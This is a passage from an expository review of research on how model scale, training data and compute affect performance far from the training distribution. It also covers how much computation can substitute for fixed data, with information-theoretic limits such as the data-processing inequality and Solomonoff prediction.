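The two Llama models predict general text equally well, but the one trained on educational pages does much better on the test questions. If these results extend to larger models, adding parameters moves a model along a curve set by its training data. However, the experiments used small models and conventional training methods. Mayilvahanan and colleagues cite a method that seems to produce a different curve by adding layers gradually during training.

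Task scores do not always follow a regular trend, even when loss does. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined existing data and found that task performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39 percent of cases, and that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval* (2026) examined search systems, which represent each text as a list of numbers. Longer lists generally improved results on unfamiliar kinds of search, but much more erratically than on familiar ones.

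### Gaps that close

An average over many kinds of text can hide groups that improve at different rates. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, therefore trained 255 language models and tracked the ratio of two losses as compute grew. If each loss follows a power law, the ratio is

L_far / L_near = c · F^(β_near − β_far)

where F is training compute, c is a constant, and the exponents β are the rates of improvement. If β_near is 0.10 and β_far is 0.12, the ratio falls by about 4.5 percent each time compute grows tenfold.

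They applied this to MMLU, a large set of exam questions, and compared other subjects with science and mathematics. With one training collection, a hundredfold increase in compute reduced the loss on science and mathematics from 2.45 to 1.56, and the loss on the humanities from 3.16 to 1.61. The humanities loss went from 29 percent higher to 3 percent higher, so the gap shrank both as a difference and as a ratio. Gaps narrowed with all three training collections, although with one of them the humanities loss was still 12 percent higher.

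The results for varieties of English were mixed. As compute grew, Canadian English caught up slightly with American English, Singaporean English kept about the same distance, and Nigerian and Sri Lankan English fell slightly further behind. These changes were below 1 percent for each tenfold increase in compute. Across ten varieties, the rate of catching up correlated strongly (0.82 to 0.84) with the number of English speakers online when researchers collected the test texts. This suggests that scale helps more with varieties that are already common in the training data, though Held and colleagues used the online population as a stand-in rather than counting how often each variety occurred in their corpora.

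Greater variety can also help models combine familiar parts in new ways (compositional generalization). In the earlier video experiments, models did better on new combinations of objects after training on more combinations. In the letter experiments, larger models still failed on the missing pair of operations. These results fit the idea that variety matters more than size here, though the two experiments used very different tasks.

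### Why CLIP was robust

The image model CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, seemed to break the usual link between near and far accuracy. It learned from 400 million captioned images collected from the web, instead of from photos that people had sorted into categories. On sketches and unusual photos, it lost much less accuracy than earlier classifiers with similar scores on ordinary photos. Researchers call this advantage effective robustness, which is a model's far accuracy minus the far accuracy the line predicts from its near accuracy. If the line predicts 60 percent and the model scores 70, its effective robustness is 10 points.

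CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once. It learned from captions, which contain more information than category names, its training objective was new, and its dataset was larger and more varied. In 2022, Fang and colleagues tested these differences separately. According to Mayilvahanan and colleagues' summary of the result, most of the changes had no effect on performance far from the training data, and only more diverse data improved it significantly.

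Experiments by Miller and colleagues are also evidence that captions are not the main cause. CLIP scored slightly above the usual line on a standard set of small photos without having been trained on that set. But conventional classifiers trained on ImageNet, without captions, scored further above the line when tested the same way. Part of the advantage may therefore come from not training the model on the near dataset, since that training can teach it patterns that hold only there.

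Diverse training data could explain CLIP's performance in two ways. CLIP might have learned concepts that apply to images unlike any in its training data, or its training data might simply have contained sketches and unusual photos. A 2024 study retrained CLIP after removing the training images most similar to the test images. Performance fell on some tests but stayed high overall, so close matches could not explain everything. A second study by the same group removed whole styles, for example by keeping only natural photos in the training set. It found that training images in the same style as the test images accounted for a large part of CLIP's performance on distant test images. Removing only close matches was too weak a test because a sketch of a dog can help CLIP recognize a sketch of a cat even if the two images are not very similar.

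The training method can still matter. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trained models to generate images or text for each category. Such a model classifies an input by finding the category most likely to have produced it. It must learn about the whole input, whereas an ordinary classifier can rely on any feature that predicts the label, such as the background. On tissue images from a new hospital, the generative method raised accuracy from 78.3 to 90.8 percent without extra data. On two of the five benchmarks, and perhaps a third, it did better on far data than its near accuracy predicted. On the other two, it improved both near and far accuracy, but far accuracy was no higher than near accuracy predicted.

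In one of those tests, which involved detecting toxic comments, accuracy on the worst-served group rose from 53.3 to 61.4 percent, but average accuracy on familiar data fell from 90.6 to 79.8 percent. Still, these experiments show that something other than data can raise a model above the line.

### When more data makes distant performance worse

Predicting the properties of materials is a clear case in which the effect of scale reverses. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) describes more than 700 tests, each made by removing a group of materials from the training data, such as every compound containing a particular element. The models had to predict formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements.

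Most of these tests were easy. For 85 percent of the removed elements, the best model's predictions explained more than 95 percent of the variation in formation energy. To see why, the researchers mapped the models' internal representations and checked how densely training examples surrounded each test material. When they removed all materials with five or more elements, 92 percent of the test materials still lay in regions that the training data covered well. On that test, more training data steadily reduced the error.

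Predictions were much harder when hydrogen, fluorine or oxygen was removed from the training data, because many compounds of these elements lay outside those regions. In one database, increasing the training set from about 10,000 to a million materials made the error on hydrogen compounds five times as large, while performance on materials similar to the training data kept improving. With little data, the errors centred on zero. With more data, the model increasingly overestimated the formation energy, as though it relied more heavily on rules that work for other elements. Longer training had a similar effect. For fluorine compounds, one model's error fell during the first 20 rounds of training and then rose.

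In one of the databases, the models' predictions for oxygen compounds were consistently too high but still had a correlation of 0.9 with the true values, so a simple correction might remove much of the error. Li, Rubungo and colleagues did not identify the root cause of the reversal.

Extra data can do harm by making a misleading clue easier to detect. Suppose a clue points to the right answer 55 percent of the time in the training data but only 45 percent of the time on far inputs. With 100 examples, random variation of about 5 points hides the pattern, and a cautious learner doesn't use it. With 10,000 examples, the variation is half a point, so the learner can detect the clue and start to use it, which improves performance near the training data but lowers it on far inputs.

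In *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026) found that more training data sometimes worsened performance on far inputs in everyday prediction tasks, such as forecasting the weather, flight delays and cooking times. They used eight datasets and varied the training set from 10,000 to about ten million rows. For most tasks, near inputs came from the same period as the training data and far inputs came from a later one. When training sets were small, adding rows mostly improved performance on both near and far inputs. From about a million rows, far performance got worse on several tasks while near performance kept improving.

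The reversals appeared when the validation data, which engineers use to choose a model's settings and decide when to stop training, came from the training period. When it came from a later period, closer to the test, performance far from the training data generally improved or levelled off as the training set grew. Much of the decline therefore came from choosing the wrong version of the model, and a modest amount of recent data could prevent it. But an engineer may not have any examples from the new conditions.

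Rubachev and colleagues tested a model that reads its training data as part of the input, giving it between 5,000 and 40,000 recent examples along with older ones. The recent examples helped, but adding more old data could still make predictions worse. This may be partly because the old data diluted the recent examples. With 10,000 old examples, 5,000 recent ones make up a third of the input, but with 500,000 old examples they make up only 1 percent.

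In the program-writing experiment, larger models did better on both familiar and unfamiliar code structures, though the gap between the two widened. This is less serious than a reversal, in which larger models would do worse on unfamiliar structures than smaller ones.

### Distant tests do not move together

A model may improve on some kinds of unfamiliar input but not others. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2026) studied this with language models that had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They fine-tuned each model on at most 128 examples from one dataset and tested it on seven others. One model with 30 billion parameters scored 86.0 percent on one unfamiliar dataset and 49.7 percent on another, where guessing would give 50 percent.

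A model that does better on near data usually does better on far data too, which makes all far scores look related. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues predicted each far score from the near score at many points during fine-tuning, then checked whether the prediction errors on different test sets rose and fell together. Often they did not. For one family of models, the correlation between the errors on two of the test sets was −0.93 at 7 billion parameters, −0.74 at 13 billion and +0.61 at 32 billion. Across the study, the correlations did not seem to strengthen with model size. They were more consistently positive in a newer small model than in an older one of similar size, so there may be some progress.

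These correlations describe changes during fine-tuning, not the effect of training larger models from scratch. They are still a reason to distrust any claim about scale based on a single test far from the training data. A company could reduce how much its model's performance falls on misspelled text without changing how much it falls on unfamiliar reasoning problems.

### Model size, amount of data and variety of data

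Companies usually increase model size, the amount of data and the variety of data together, so we can't tell from their results which one changed the curve. Some experiments vary them separately. Rubachev and colleagues trained 95,700 small networks of different sizes. On near data, larger networks did better, and their advantage grew with the size of the training set. On far data, adding parameters beyond about 100,000 brought little or no consistent gain on most tasks, even where more data still helped.

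Held and colleagues found that increasing model size changed the gaps between varieties of English, but adding training text at a fixed model size left them almost unchanged. Translation shows a similar contrast. Bansal and colleagues found that more data improved results on most test sets at similar rates. They cite an earlier study in which increasing model size improved results at very different rates depending on whether the test sentences originated in the source or the target language.

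This is not a general rule. The forecasting models of Yao and colleagues showed the opposite pattern in log-likelihood, where the gap stayed constant as models grew but widened as data grew. The dialect result also seems to conflict with the finding that model size hardly affects the loss-to-loss curve. However, the dialect gaps changed by only a few percent, which may be too little to notice on a plot of thousands of checkpoints.

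The evidence on variety in training data is more consistent, but the variety has to be relevant. Miller and colleagues fine-tuned classifiers pretrained on ImageNet. On animal photos, these classifiers showed a different relationship between accuracy at familiar camera locations and accuracy at new ones than models trained only on the camera photos. On satellite images, pretraining improved accuracy both near the training data and far from it, but the relationship between the two stayed the same. They suggest that ImageNet shows objects from many angles, which helps when a camera's viewpoint changes but not when every picture is taken from directly overhead.

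More training data does not always add variety. In an especially clear example, Rubachev and colleagues trained weather models only on data from late spring and tested them on data from July. A larger sample from late spring would describe late spring more precisely, but it would still contain no July weather.

### A shorter distance or a gentler slope

Wider training data can improve a model's performance on inputs that were far from the original data without changing how it performs at any given distance. Suppose a model succeeds on 90 percent of inputs at distance zero and loses 10 percentage points with each unit of distance. Three test inputs at distances 1, 3 and 5 have success rates of 80, 60 and 40 percent, which average 60. If new training data halves the three distances, the rates become 85, 75 and 65 percent and the average rises to 75, although the model still loses 10 points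 per unit.

Now suppose that the distances stay the same but the model loses only 5 points per unit. The success rates are again 85, 75 and 65 percent, so we can't tell from them whether the model has become better at handling unfamiliar inputs or the inputs are now closer to its training data.

The difference matters for inputs that the new data did not bring closer. An input still at distance 6 has a success rate of 30 percent if only the distances shrank, and 60 percent if the slope became gentler. Shorter distances may be enough for a developer who can predict what users will ask, but someone who wants a model to work on problems that nobody has written about needs a gentler slope.

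To tell whether more training data flattens the curve or only shortens the distances, researchers have to recalculate the distances for each training set and compare models at equal distances. The co-folding study did this for Boltz-2, whose extra training data seemed to shorten the distances without flattening the curve. In the materials study, more data improved performance on test materials that the training data already surrounded, but on those outside it helped little or even made performance worse.

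Many other results leave the question open. In the loss-to-loss experiments, the Llama model trained on educational pages had a loss of 2.24 on MMLU's exam questions, compared with 5.33 for the one trained on general web pages. Educational pages are probably closer to exam questions than general web pages are, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not measure the distance. Li, Kumar and Pathak similarly describe diverse data as helping image classifiers by making everything part of the training distribution.

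Goddard and colleagues' experiments with linear functions are the best evidence that variety in the training data can also make performance fall more slowly with distance. Unlike the broadly trained models, the narrowly trained ones did worse outside their training range, even on tasks that were no further from their training data. Variety therefore changed the rule that the models learned, which changed how well they performed at a given distance.

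## How far computation can replace data when the data are fixed

More varied data can make performance fall less with distance, but the supply of text is growing slowly. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites 2024 estimates that web text grows by 3 percent a year, while the compute used to train language models quadruples each year. At those rates, five years bring 16 percent more text and about a thousand times more compute. Developers could then process all the available text many times over, so it matters how much more models can learn from it with the extra computation.

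### An infinitely large model

In the scaling law L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, infinitely many parameters would remove the model penalty A/N^α but not the data penalty B/D^β. Patel compares these two penalties in *The data black hole at the center of AI* to argue that infinitely many parameters would cut the need for data only about tenfold.

Suppose a developer has a fixed compute budget, which is proportional to N times D, and divides it between N and D so that the loss is as low as possible. At the best division, making the model 1 percent larger and the dataset 1 percent smaller no longer helps. That trade lowers the model penalty by about α percent and raises the data penalty by about β percent, so at the best division

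α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β

DeepMind's exponents were α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which makes the model penalty 0.28/0.34, or 0.82, times the data penalty. If the data penalty is 1 unit, the two add up to 1.82. An infinite model has no model penalty, so it reaches the same loss with a data penalty of 1.82. The data penalty is proportional to 1/D^0.28, so the infinite model needs 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less data.

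A and B cancel out, so the factor is the same at every scale. If the infinite model keeps all its data instead, the two penalties together fall by 45 percent, which is the most that increasing model size can achieve. A 2026 fit discussed below has quite different exponents, α = 0.283 and β = 0.435, but also gives a factor of 8.5.

However, DeepMind fitted this law to models that were trained on each token roughly once. The calculation therefore gives a limit on what larger models can do under ordinary training, but it doesn't show whether a developer could use the same text more effectively.

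### Unlimited compute on 200 million tokens

Kim and colleagues tested how far computation can replace data by giving models only 200 million tokens of web text and as much computation as they could use. Training larger models and going through the text several times helped only up to a point, because the models began to memorize the text and their loss on new text rose. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

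The remedy was stronger regularisation, a general term for methods that discourage memorization. They used weight decay, which keeps pulling every parameter towards zero during training, so that only patterns with steady support in the data survive. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With this change, larger models always did better, and the loss closely followed

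L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is in billions of parameters. By this formula, the 1.4-billion-parameter model is already within 0.04 of the loss of an infinitely large one.

They then trained several models on the same text, with different random starting values and a different order of examples, and averaged the predictions of this group, called an ensemble. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each beat the 3.43 predicted for a single infinitely large model. One theory is that a text contains several clues to the next word, each model tends to rely on only some of them, and averaging combines them. The best ensembles used models that were somewhat overfitted, trained for more epochs and with less weight decay than would suit a model used alone.

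| Training method, on 200 million tokens | Loss |
|---|---|
| Repetition and larger models, usual weight decay | 3.75 (best measured) |
| Strong weight decay, infinitely large model | 3.43 (limit) |
| Infinitely many 300-million-parameter models | 3.34 (limit) |
| The same, with settings chosen for the ensemble | 3.27 (limit) |
| Infinitely many infinitely large models | 3.17 (limit) |

The first method would need about 5.17 times as much text to reach 3.17. Without extrapolation to infinity, an ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models did as well as the first method would with 3.75 times as much text.

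Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with up to 1.6 billion tokens. The loss fell with more data at nearly the same rate for every method, with exponents of 0.23 to 0.24, which suggests that the gain is equivalent to multiplying the data by a constant. If so, unlimited compute changes the data penalty from B/D^β to B/(5.17·D)^β. With β = 0.235, the penalty is about a third smaller at every corpus size.

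Some of the improvement remains without a large ensemble. A single 300-million-parameter model, trained on a mixture of the original text and text generated by an ensemble of eight models, kept 83 percent of the ensemble's advantage. Text from just one model could also be used to train a new model of the same size that performed better than the first. This is possible because the first model had not extracted everything in the 200 million tokens it was trained on, and a second round of training extracted more.

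### What a repeated token is worth

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, built the value of reused text into the scaling law. They call tokens fresh the first time a model sees them and derived if they come from repeating or paraphrasing text already in the corpus. With D fresh tokens and D′ derived ones, their law is

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + η·D′)^β

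where η is the value of a derived token relative to a fresh one. At η = 1 a repeated token is as good as new, and at η = 0 it is useless. They fitted the law to more than 300 training runs, with models of 14 million to 600 million parameters.

The value η falls as repetition continues, and it falls fast enough that the total contribution of derived tokens levels off. If r is the number of extra passes, the extra passes are together worth

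R · (1 − e^(−r/R))

copies of the corpus. This approaches R as r grows, so no amount of repetition makes a corpus worth more than 1 + R times its size. The ceiling R depends on model size and on the number of fresh tokens per parameter:

ln R = 10.93 − 0.42 · ln(D/N) − 0.41 · ln N

For a model with 600 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, which is 12 billion tokens, R comes to 4.0. The law then gives these values:

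| Passes through the corpus | Worth in fresh corpora | Data penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 4.3 | 0.36 |
| 16 | 4.9 | 0.34 |
| Unlimited | 5.0 | 0.34 |

Repeating the training data without limit removes half the penalty for having too little data. Most of that gain comes in the first four passes, and passes after the sixteenth add almost nothing.

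With the fitted exponents, the effects of model size nearly cancel when the corpus is fixed, so the ceiling depends almost entirely on corpus size. The ceiling is about 23 times the corpus for 200 million tokens and 5 times for 12 billion. Extending the formula to 15 trillion tokens gives only 1.2 times. This last figure is very uncertain because the largest corpus in the study had 30 billion tokens, but it suggests that computation replaces data best when data are extremely scarce.

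The two studies use different baselines, which may be why this finding seems to conflict with the constant factor of 5.17. Qin and colleagues compare repetition with a single pass, whereas Kim and colleagues compare their best method with one that already repeats the text. Repetition could become less valuable as corpora grow while regularisation and ensembles keep adding a constant factor. Neither study tested this on a corpus as large as those leading developers use.

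### Paraphrases and artificial languages

Qin and colleagues found that training on paraphrases of the data worked better than repeating it exactly only for small models. At 20 tokens per parameter, paraphrases were clearly better below about 50 million parameters, and repetition was clearly better above about 190 million.

In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) got more from paraphrases by tuning how they mixed them with the original text. They again used 200 million tokens, with a 300-million-parameter model. Adding 32 paraphrases of each document lowered the loss from 3.55 to 3.41, equivalent to having 1.48 times as much data, and the gain then seemed to level off. Joining all the versions of a document into one long document raised the factor to 1.64. Inserting explanations between parts of the original document, describing how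 each part leads to the next, raised it to 1.80, with less sign of levelling off.

But a separate model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote the paraphrases and explanations, and it had been trained on far more than 200 million tokens. Some of its knowledge may have entered the new text, so part of the gain may come from extra data. The study argues that this does not explain the whole gain, partly because more capable student models benefited more. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026) avoids this problem by having a model generate its own additional training text from a fixed corpus, without an outside instruction-trained model.

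A computer can also generate training data from rules alone. *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) examined training a model on such data before any language. One kind consists of brackets of many types, in which every opening bracket must eventually be closed. Another records grids of symbols that change step by step according to a fixed local rule. Neither contains facts about the world, but predicting them might teach a model to keep track of connections between distant symbols, which is useful for language too.

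Adding artificial training to the usual training gave a small improvement in models that had only 50 or 100 million tokens of text. When the parameters' starting values were well chosen, the improvement was gone by a billion tokens. When both kinds of training shared a fixed amount of compute, further passes over the same 100 million tokens of text always gave a lower loss than artificial data did. The models also began to lose their skill at the artificial task as soon as they started training on language.

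### Gains that come from a weak baseline

Stern and colleagues first reproduced an earlier result in which artificial data improved perplexity by 5.4 percent. They then changed the scale of the random numbers that represent each token at the start of training. This improved the ordinary model by 9.0 percent, and the advantage of the artificial data disappeared.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found a similar problem in research on diffusion language models, which learn by filling in hidden tokens instead of predicting the next one. These models had appeared to perform much better than ordinary models when data were scarce. In one comparison on 100 million tokens, the diffusion model's loss was 3.60 and the ordinary model's was 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model's loss fell to 3.48 and the ordinary model's to 3.42. The two were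 about equal, since the diffusion figure is only an upper limit on the true loss. Training an ordinary model on partly hidden text alongside the full text still helped a little, about as much as having 1.3 times as much data.

In the infinite-compute study, Kim and colleagues continued training an existing model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, and an ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests. A single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens with the dataset's original settings averaged 39.2 percent, so they report a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. This is the study's most impressive figure, but it needs the same caution, because nearly two fifths of the improvement on the 4 billion tokens came from updating the parameters after smaller batches of examples, which might also have helped the model trained on 73 billion.

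### The slowrun benchmark

The slowrun challenge is a shared benchmark that makes such comparisons easier. Researchers train on 100 million tokens of web text with no limit on compute, and the lowest loss on new text wins. *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) measured its gains against nanochat, a public recipe for training small language models.

An ensemble of eight models, each trained for 32 epochs, performed about as well as the nanochat recipe would with 10 times as much data. Mandal and colleagues improved on this by saving many versions of a model during one long run. They repeatedly raised the learning rate, which pushes the model away from its current solution, then lowered it until the model settled into a new one. Each version learned partly from the predictions of the version before it. They then used a small set of unseen text to set each version's weight in the ensemble.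 The chosen versions were often not the best individually, but they made different mistakes.

With the same total of 256 epochs, this ensemble method was equivalent to having about 12 times as much data. Extending it to 960 epochs raised the factor only to 12.9. Using the ensemble also takes a lot of computation, because every model in it has to process every token, although training one model to imitate the ensemble could reduce this.

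A factor of 12.9 exceeds the limit of 8.5 for an infinitely large model under the scaling law, but it doesn't contradict the law, which describes a single model trained in the ordinary way. Patel's broader point still holds, because he estimates that people need thousands to millions of times less data than models, a much larger gap than 12.9.

Computation can also replace some data when text is plentiful. *Mixture-of-Loops Transformer* (2026) compares an ordinary model trained on 400 billion tokens with a 700-million-parameter model that passes each token through the same layers twice. This looping doubles the computation per token and adds almost no parameters. The looped model reached the ordinary model's final loss after 233 billion tokens, which cut the data needed by a factor of 1.7 but took about 16 percent more computation than the ordinary model's full training. The factor ranged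 from 1.4 to 2.1 across different kinds of text.

### How firm the limits are

The limiting losses are extrapolations. Kim and colleagues fitted each curve for model size to only four sizes, using a formula with three adjustable parameters, so a good fit is weak evidence that the curve continues as predicted. The figure of 3.17 requires two extrapolations, one to infinitely many models and another to infinite model size. Repeating the single-model experiment with different random seeds changed its limit by at most 0.02. This suggests that random variation has little effect on that limit, but it doesn't show that the formula holds for much larger models.

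The fit by Qin and colleagues is also sensitive to which runs it includes. They dropped 15 small runs, out of 356, as outliers. With those runs included, the data exponent β would have been 0.30 instead of about 0.44.

The form of the law is also in doubt. Adding the two penalties implies that extra data lower the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. Xu, Wu and colleagues trained five sizes of model on four sizes of corpus, from 100 to 400 million tokens, and found that larger models gained more from extra text. This makes sense, because a small model may already have more text than it can absorb. They propose a law that combines the two penalties before raising them to a power:

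L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

Here U is the number of distinct tokens, and ρ controls how sharply the limit switches from model size to data. When fitted to the three smaller corpora, this law predicted losses on the largest corpus with a typical error of 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the additive law. Patel's factor of about 10 depends on the additive law, which works poorly when data are scarce.

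The new law still leaves a data penalty when the model is infinitely large. With U in billions of tokens, the limit is

L = 0.306 + 2.249/U^0.125

An infinite model would have a loss of 3.31 with 100 million tokens and 3.06 with 200 million. The first term, the loss that would remain with unlimited data, is implausibly far from the 1.89 to 1.96 that Kim and colleagues estimated using text from the same web collection. Differences in how the two studies split text into tokens probably account for little of that gap. The laws may be useful for estimating the effect of doubling the data, but they are unreliable for predicting the loss with unlimited data.

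Such a limit also applies only to a particular training method. In the experiments on 200 million tokens, the estimated limit on loss fell from 3.43 to 3.17 as the method improved on the same text. Nobody knows the lowest loss that any method could reach with those tokens, so a better algorithm could get more from the same corpus than any of these estimates indicate.

### Familiar text and distant inputs

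All of these losses measure how well a model predicts new text from its own training distribution, so they are only indirect evidence about the falloff. Qin and colleagues also tested their models on tasks such as reading comprehension and common-sense questions. When they plotted the results against loss on familiar text, models trained with one pass, many passes or paraphrases all fell on the same curve. This resembles the earlier finding that the training data largely determine how a model's loss on one kind of text relates to its loss on another. The shared curve suggests that extra computation on a fixed corpus improves task results only as much as the lower loss on familiar text would predict.

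One result hints at a larger benefit further from the training data. In the megadoc experiments, training on long documents improved the loss on computer-science papers more than on ordinary web pages. The papers are much longer than most of the training documents, so training on long documents could explain the difference. The outside model that generated the extra text may also have been trained on many such papers.

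None of these studies measured how far the test items were from the training text. Experiments with fixed data would be well suited to measuring this, because repetition, weight decay and ensembles do not change those distances the way new data would. If performance fell less steeply with distance, the extra computation would have to be the cause.

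## What must be observed and what can be computed

In the experiments with fixed data, better training methods lowered the limit on loss but never removed it. A general argument implies that no method could. Logic and known rules do not determine some facts about the world, such as who won yesterday's election. Computing on a dataset cannot add information about those facts, and a learner with no information about a fact can only fall back on its starting assumptions, which may be wrong. If this argument is correct, no amount of computation can replace observation.

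Hardly anyone disputes that some facts can only be learned by observation. People disagree about how much of what we want to know depends on such facts, and how much a clever enough learner could work out from the data it already has.

### The data-processing inequality

The claim that computing on data adds no information is a theorem, the data-processing inequality. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply it to training. Let X be the part of the world we want to know about, D the dataset and Z the trained model. If training uses nothing connected with X except D, then

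I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D)

where I is mutual information, measured in bits. Suppose a detective has eight equally likely suspects, which is three bits of uncertainty, and a witness statement narrows them to two. The statement carries two bits. However long the detective studies it, one bit of uncertainty remains.

The proof splits the information that D and Z jointly carry about X in two ways:

I(X; D) + I(X; Z | D) = I(X; Z) + I(X; D | Z)

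The second term on the left, which is what the model adds for someone who already has the data, is zero because the model depends on the world only through the data. The last term on the right can't be negative, so I(X; Z) can't exceed I(X; D). Random numbers used during training don't change this, because they are independent of X.

For example, suppose a machine stamps a product with a random 20-bit serial number that nobody has seen. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, equally likely numbers, so any guess has a one in 1,048,576 chance of being right. A model can't improve that chance by training on more books or computing for longer. Seeing the first ten bits raises the chance to one in 1,024, and seeing all twenty makes the answer certain.

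The example depends on the number being truly random. If a known formula had produced the serial numbers from a short starting value, a few earlier ones might be enough to calculate the next. Most facts are also more connected to other facts than a random number is. The inequality proves that there is a limit to what a model can learn from a dataset, but the limit may be very high.

### How fast an ideal learner would learn

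In 1964, Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that shows what learning would be like with unlimited computation. It considers every computer program that could be producing its observations. A program K bits long starts with a weight of about 2^(−K), so shorter programs count for more. Each new observation then shifts weight towards the programs that predicted it well.

Solomonoff later proved a limit on this predictor's total error. Marcus Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives it for sequences of zeros and ones:

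Σ E[(p − q)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ)

Here p is the predictor's probability that the next digit is 1, and q is the true probability. The sum runs over every step of a sequence that may never end. K(μ), the complexity of the environment μ, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. The choice of programming language can add a fixed constant to K(μ).

The limit follows from the starting weights. The predictor gives any sequence at least 2^(−K) times the probability that the true environment gives it. Its total expected loss is therefore at most K · ln 2 higher than the loss of someone who knows the environment. The squared error at each step is at most half of that step's extra loss.

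If the environment takes 1,000 bits to describe, the total squared error is below about 347. The predictor's probabilities can then be wrong by 0.1 or more at most about 35,000 times on average, even in an endless sequence. Suppose the sequence is our serial number, repeated forever. The predictor gives each of the first 20 digits a probability of about one half when the true probability is one, so the squared error is 0.25 per digit and 5 in total, below the limit of 6.9 for 20 bits. Once the repetition becomes clear, the errors almost stop. Unlimited computation makes learning fast, but the predictor still has to observe the 20 digits.

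No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor, because its weights can't be computed exactly. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) studied models that only approximate it. If a model's total loss, averaged over environments according to their starting weights, is η bits above the ideal, its extra squared error is also around η on average. But in a single environment with starting weight w, the extra error can be as large as about η/w. If η is 0.01 and w is one in a million, the extra error can reach about 10,000, whereas the ideal predictor's error in the same environment is around 20 at most.

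A model can be almost perfect on average and still fail badly on inputs that were rare in its training. Li and Teng prove this by making a model's predictions bad only after an opening sequence that almost never occurs. The average error barely rises, but in the environment that always starts with that sequence, the model makes one bad prediction after another. They also show that the error stays small if no environment becomes much more common in use than it was in training.

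### Chaos and the precision of measurements

Sometimes we know the rules exactly and still can't predict, because our measurements of the starting point are too coarse. Consider an idealised chaotic system in which errors double every two days. If ε is the starting error and Δ is the largest error that leaves a forecast useful, the forecast lasts for

T = 2 days × log₂(Δ/ε)

Measurements that are 1,000 times finer add 2 × log₂(1,000) days, or about 20. Adding another 20 days would require measurements a million times finer than the original ones. Once a computer can solve the equations accurately, a faster one adds no more days, because the remaining error comes from the measurements.

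Reducing the starting error extends forecasts less in the real atmosphere than in the idealised system. *What is the predictability limit of midlatitude weather?* (2019) puts the current limit for useful forecasts at around 10 days. According to *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025), that study found that a tenfold reduction in starting error would extend the limit to about 15 days, a gain of about 5 days compared with 6.6 in the idealised system. Further reductions add less and less time in the atmosphere, because the smallest disturbances grow fastest.

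The 2025 study produced skilful forecasts of past weather at least 33 days ahead by using machine learning to adjust the starting conditions until the forecasts improved. These adjustments depended on the forecasts' errors, which can only be measured against the weather that followed. The extra information therefore came from later observations, which a forecaster couldn't have had at the time.

### When the rules are known

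The argument seems to prove too much about games and mathematics. DeepMind gave its game-playing program AlphaZero only the rules of chess, which fit on a page, and the program became better than any human by playing against itself. By the standard of the data-processing inequality, it learned almost nothing, because the rules already determine the best move in every position.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, trace this puzzle to an assumption that computation is free. A mind with unlimited computation would know the best move as soon as it knew the rules, but any real player has to work it out. They therefore define information relative to a learner with a computing limit T. Among all programs P that can assign probabilities to the data within that limit, they choose the one that minimizes

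|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is the average number of bits needed to write down the data X using the program. At the minimum, |P| is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure that such a learner can extract. The other term is the information that still looks random to the learner. For a neural network, a rough estimate of epiplexity is the area between the training loss curve and its final level.

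One test of the idea used rows of 64 cells, each either on or off. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Language models had to predict the row after 48 steps from the starting row. Under rule 15, they soon predicted perfectly and there was little to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress, because the result was effectively random to them. Under rule 54, their predictions kept improving slowly, and the measured epiplexity was high. The three rules are about equally short and take the same amount of computation to run, so the same amount of computation can produce something worth learning, trivial patterns or only noise.

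Epiplexity doesn't measure whether the structure is useful for a particular task. The serial number must still be observed, because no computation on other data can reveal it. Self-play works because the missing knowledge followed from rules the program already had.

### Learning with no data at all

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) extended self-play beyond games. One network writes short computer programs, and another learns to predict their output. The first network is rewarded when its programs push the second further in the direction it has recently been learning, so programs that are trivial or produce pure noise receive little reward. Neither network trains on real data, although the researchers used some real text and DNA to choose settings.

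With more computation, the second network got steadily better at predicting real text, images and music, and its loss fell at rates comparable to those of models trained directly on such data. Programs drawn at random helped much less. 164 million of them produced no recognizable mathematical sequences except arithmetic ones, while the trained network wrote programs for Fibonacci and cubic sequences within 512 rounds.

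To explain the result, Cowsik and colleagues split the data penalty in the scaling law into two parts:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ

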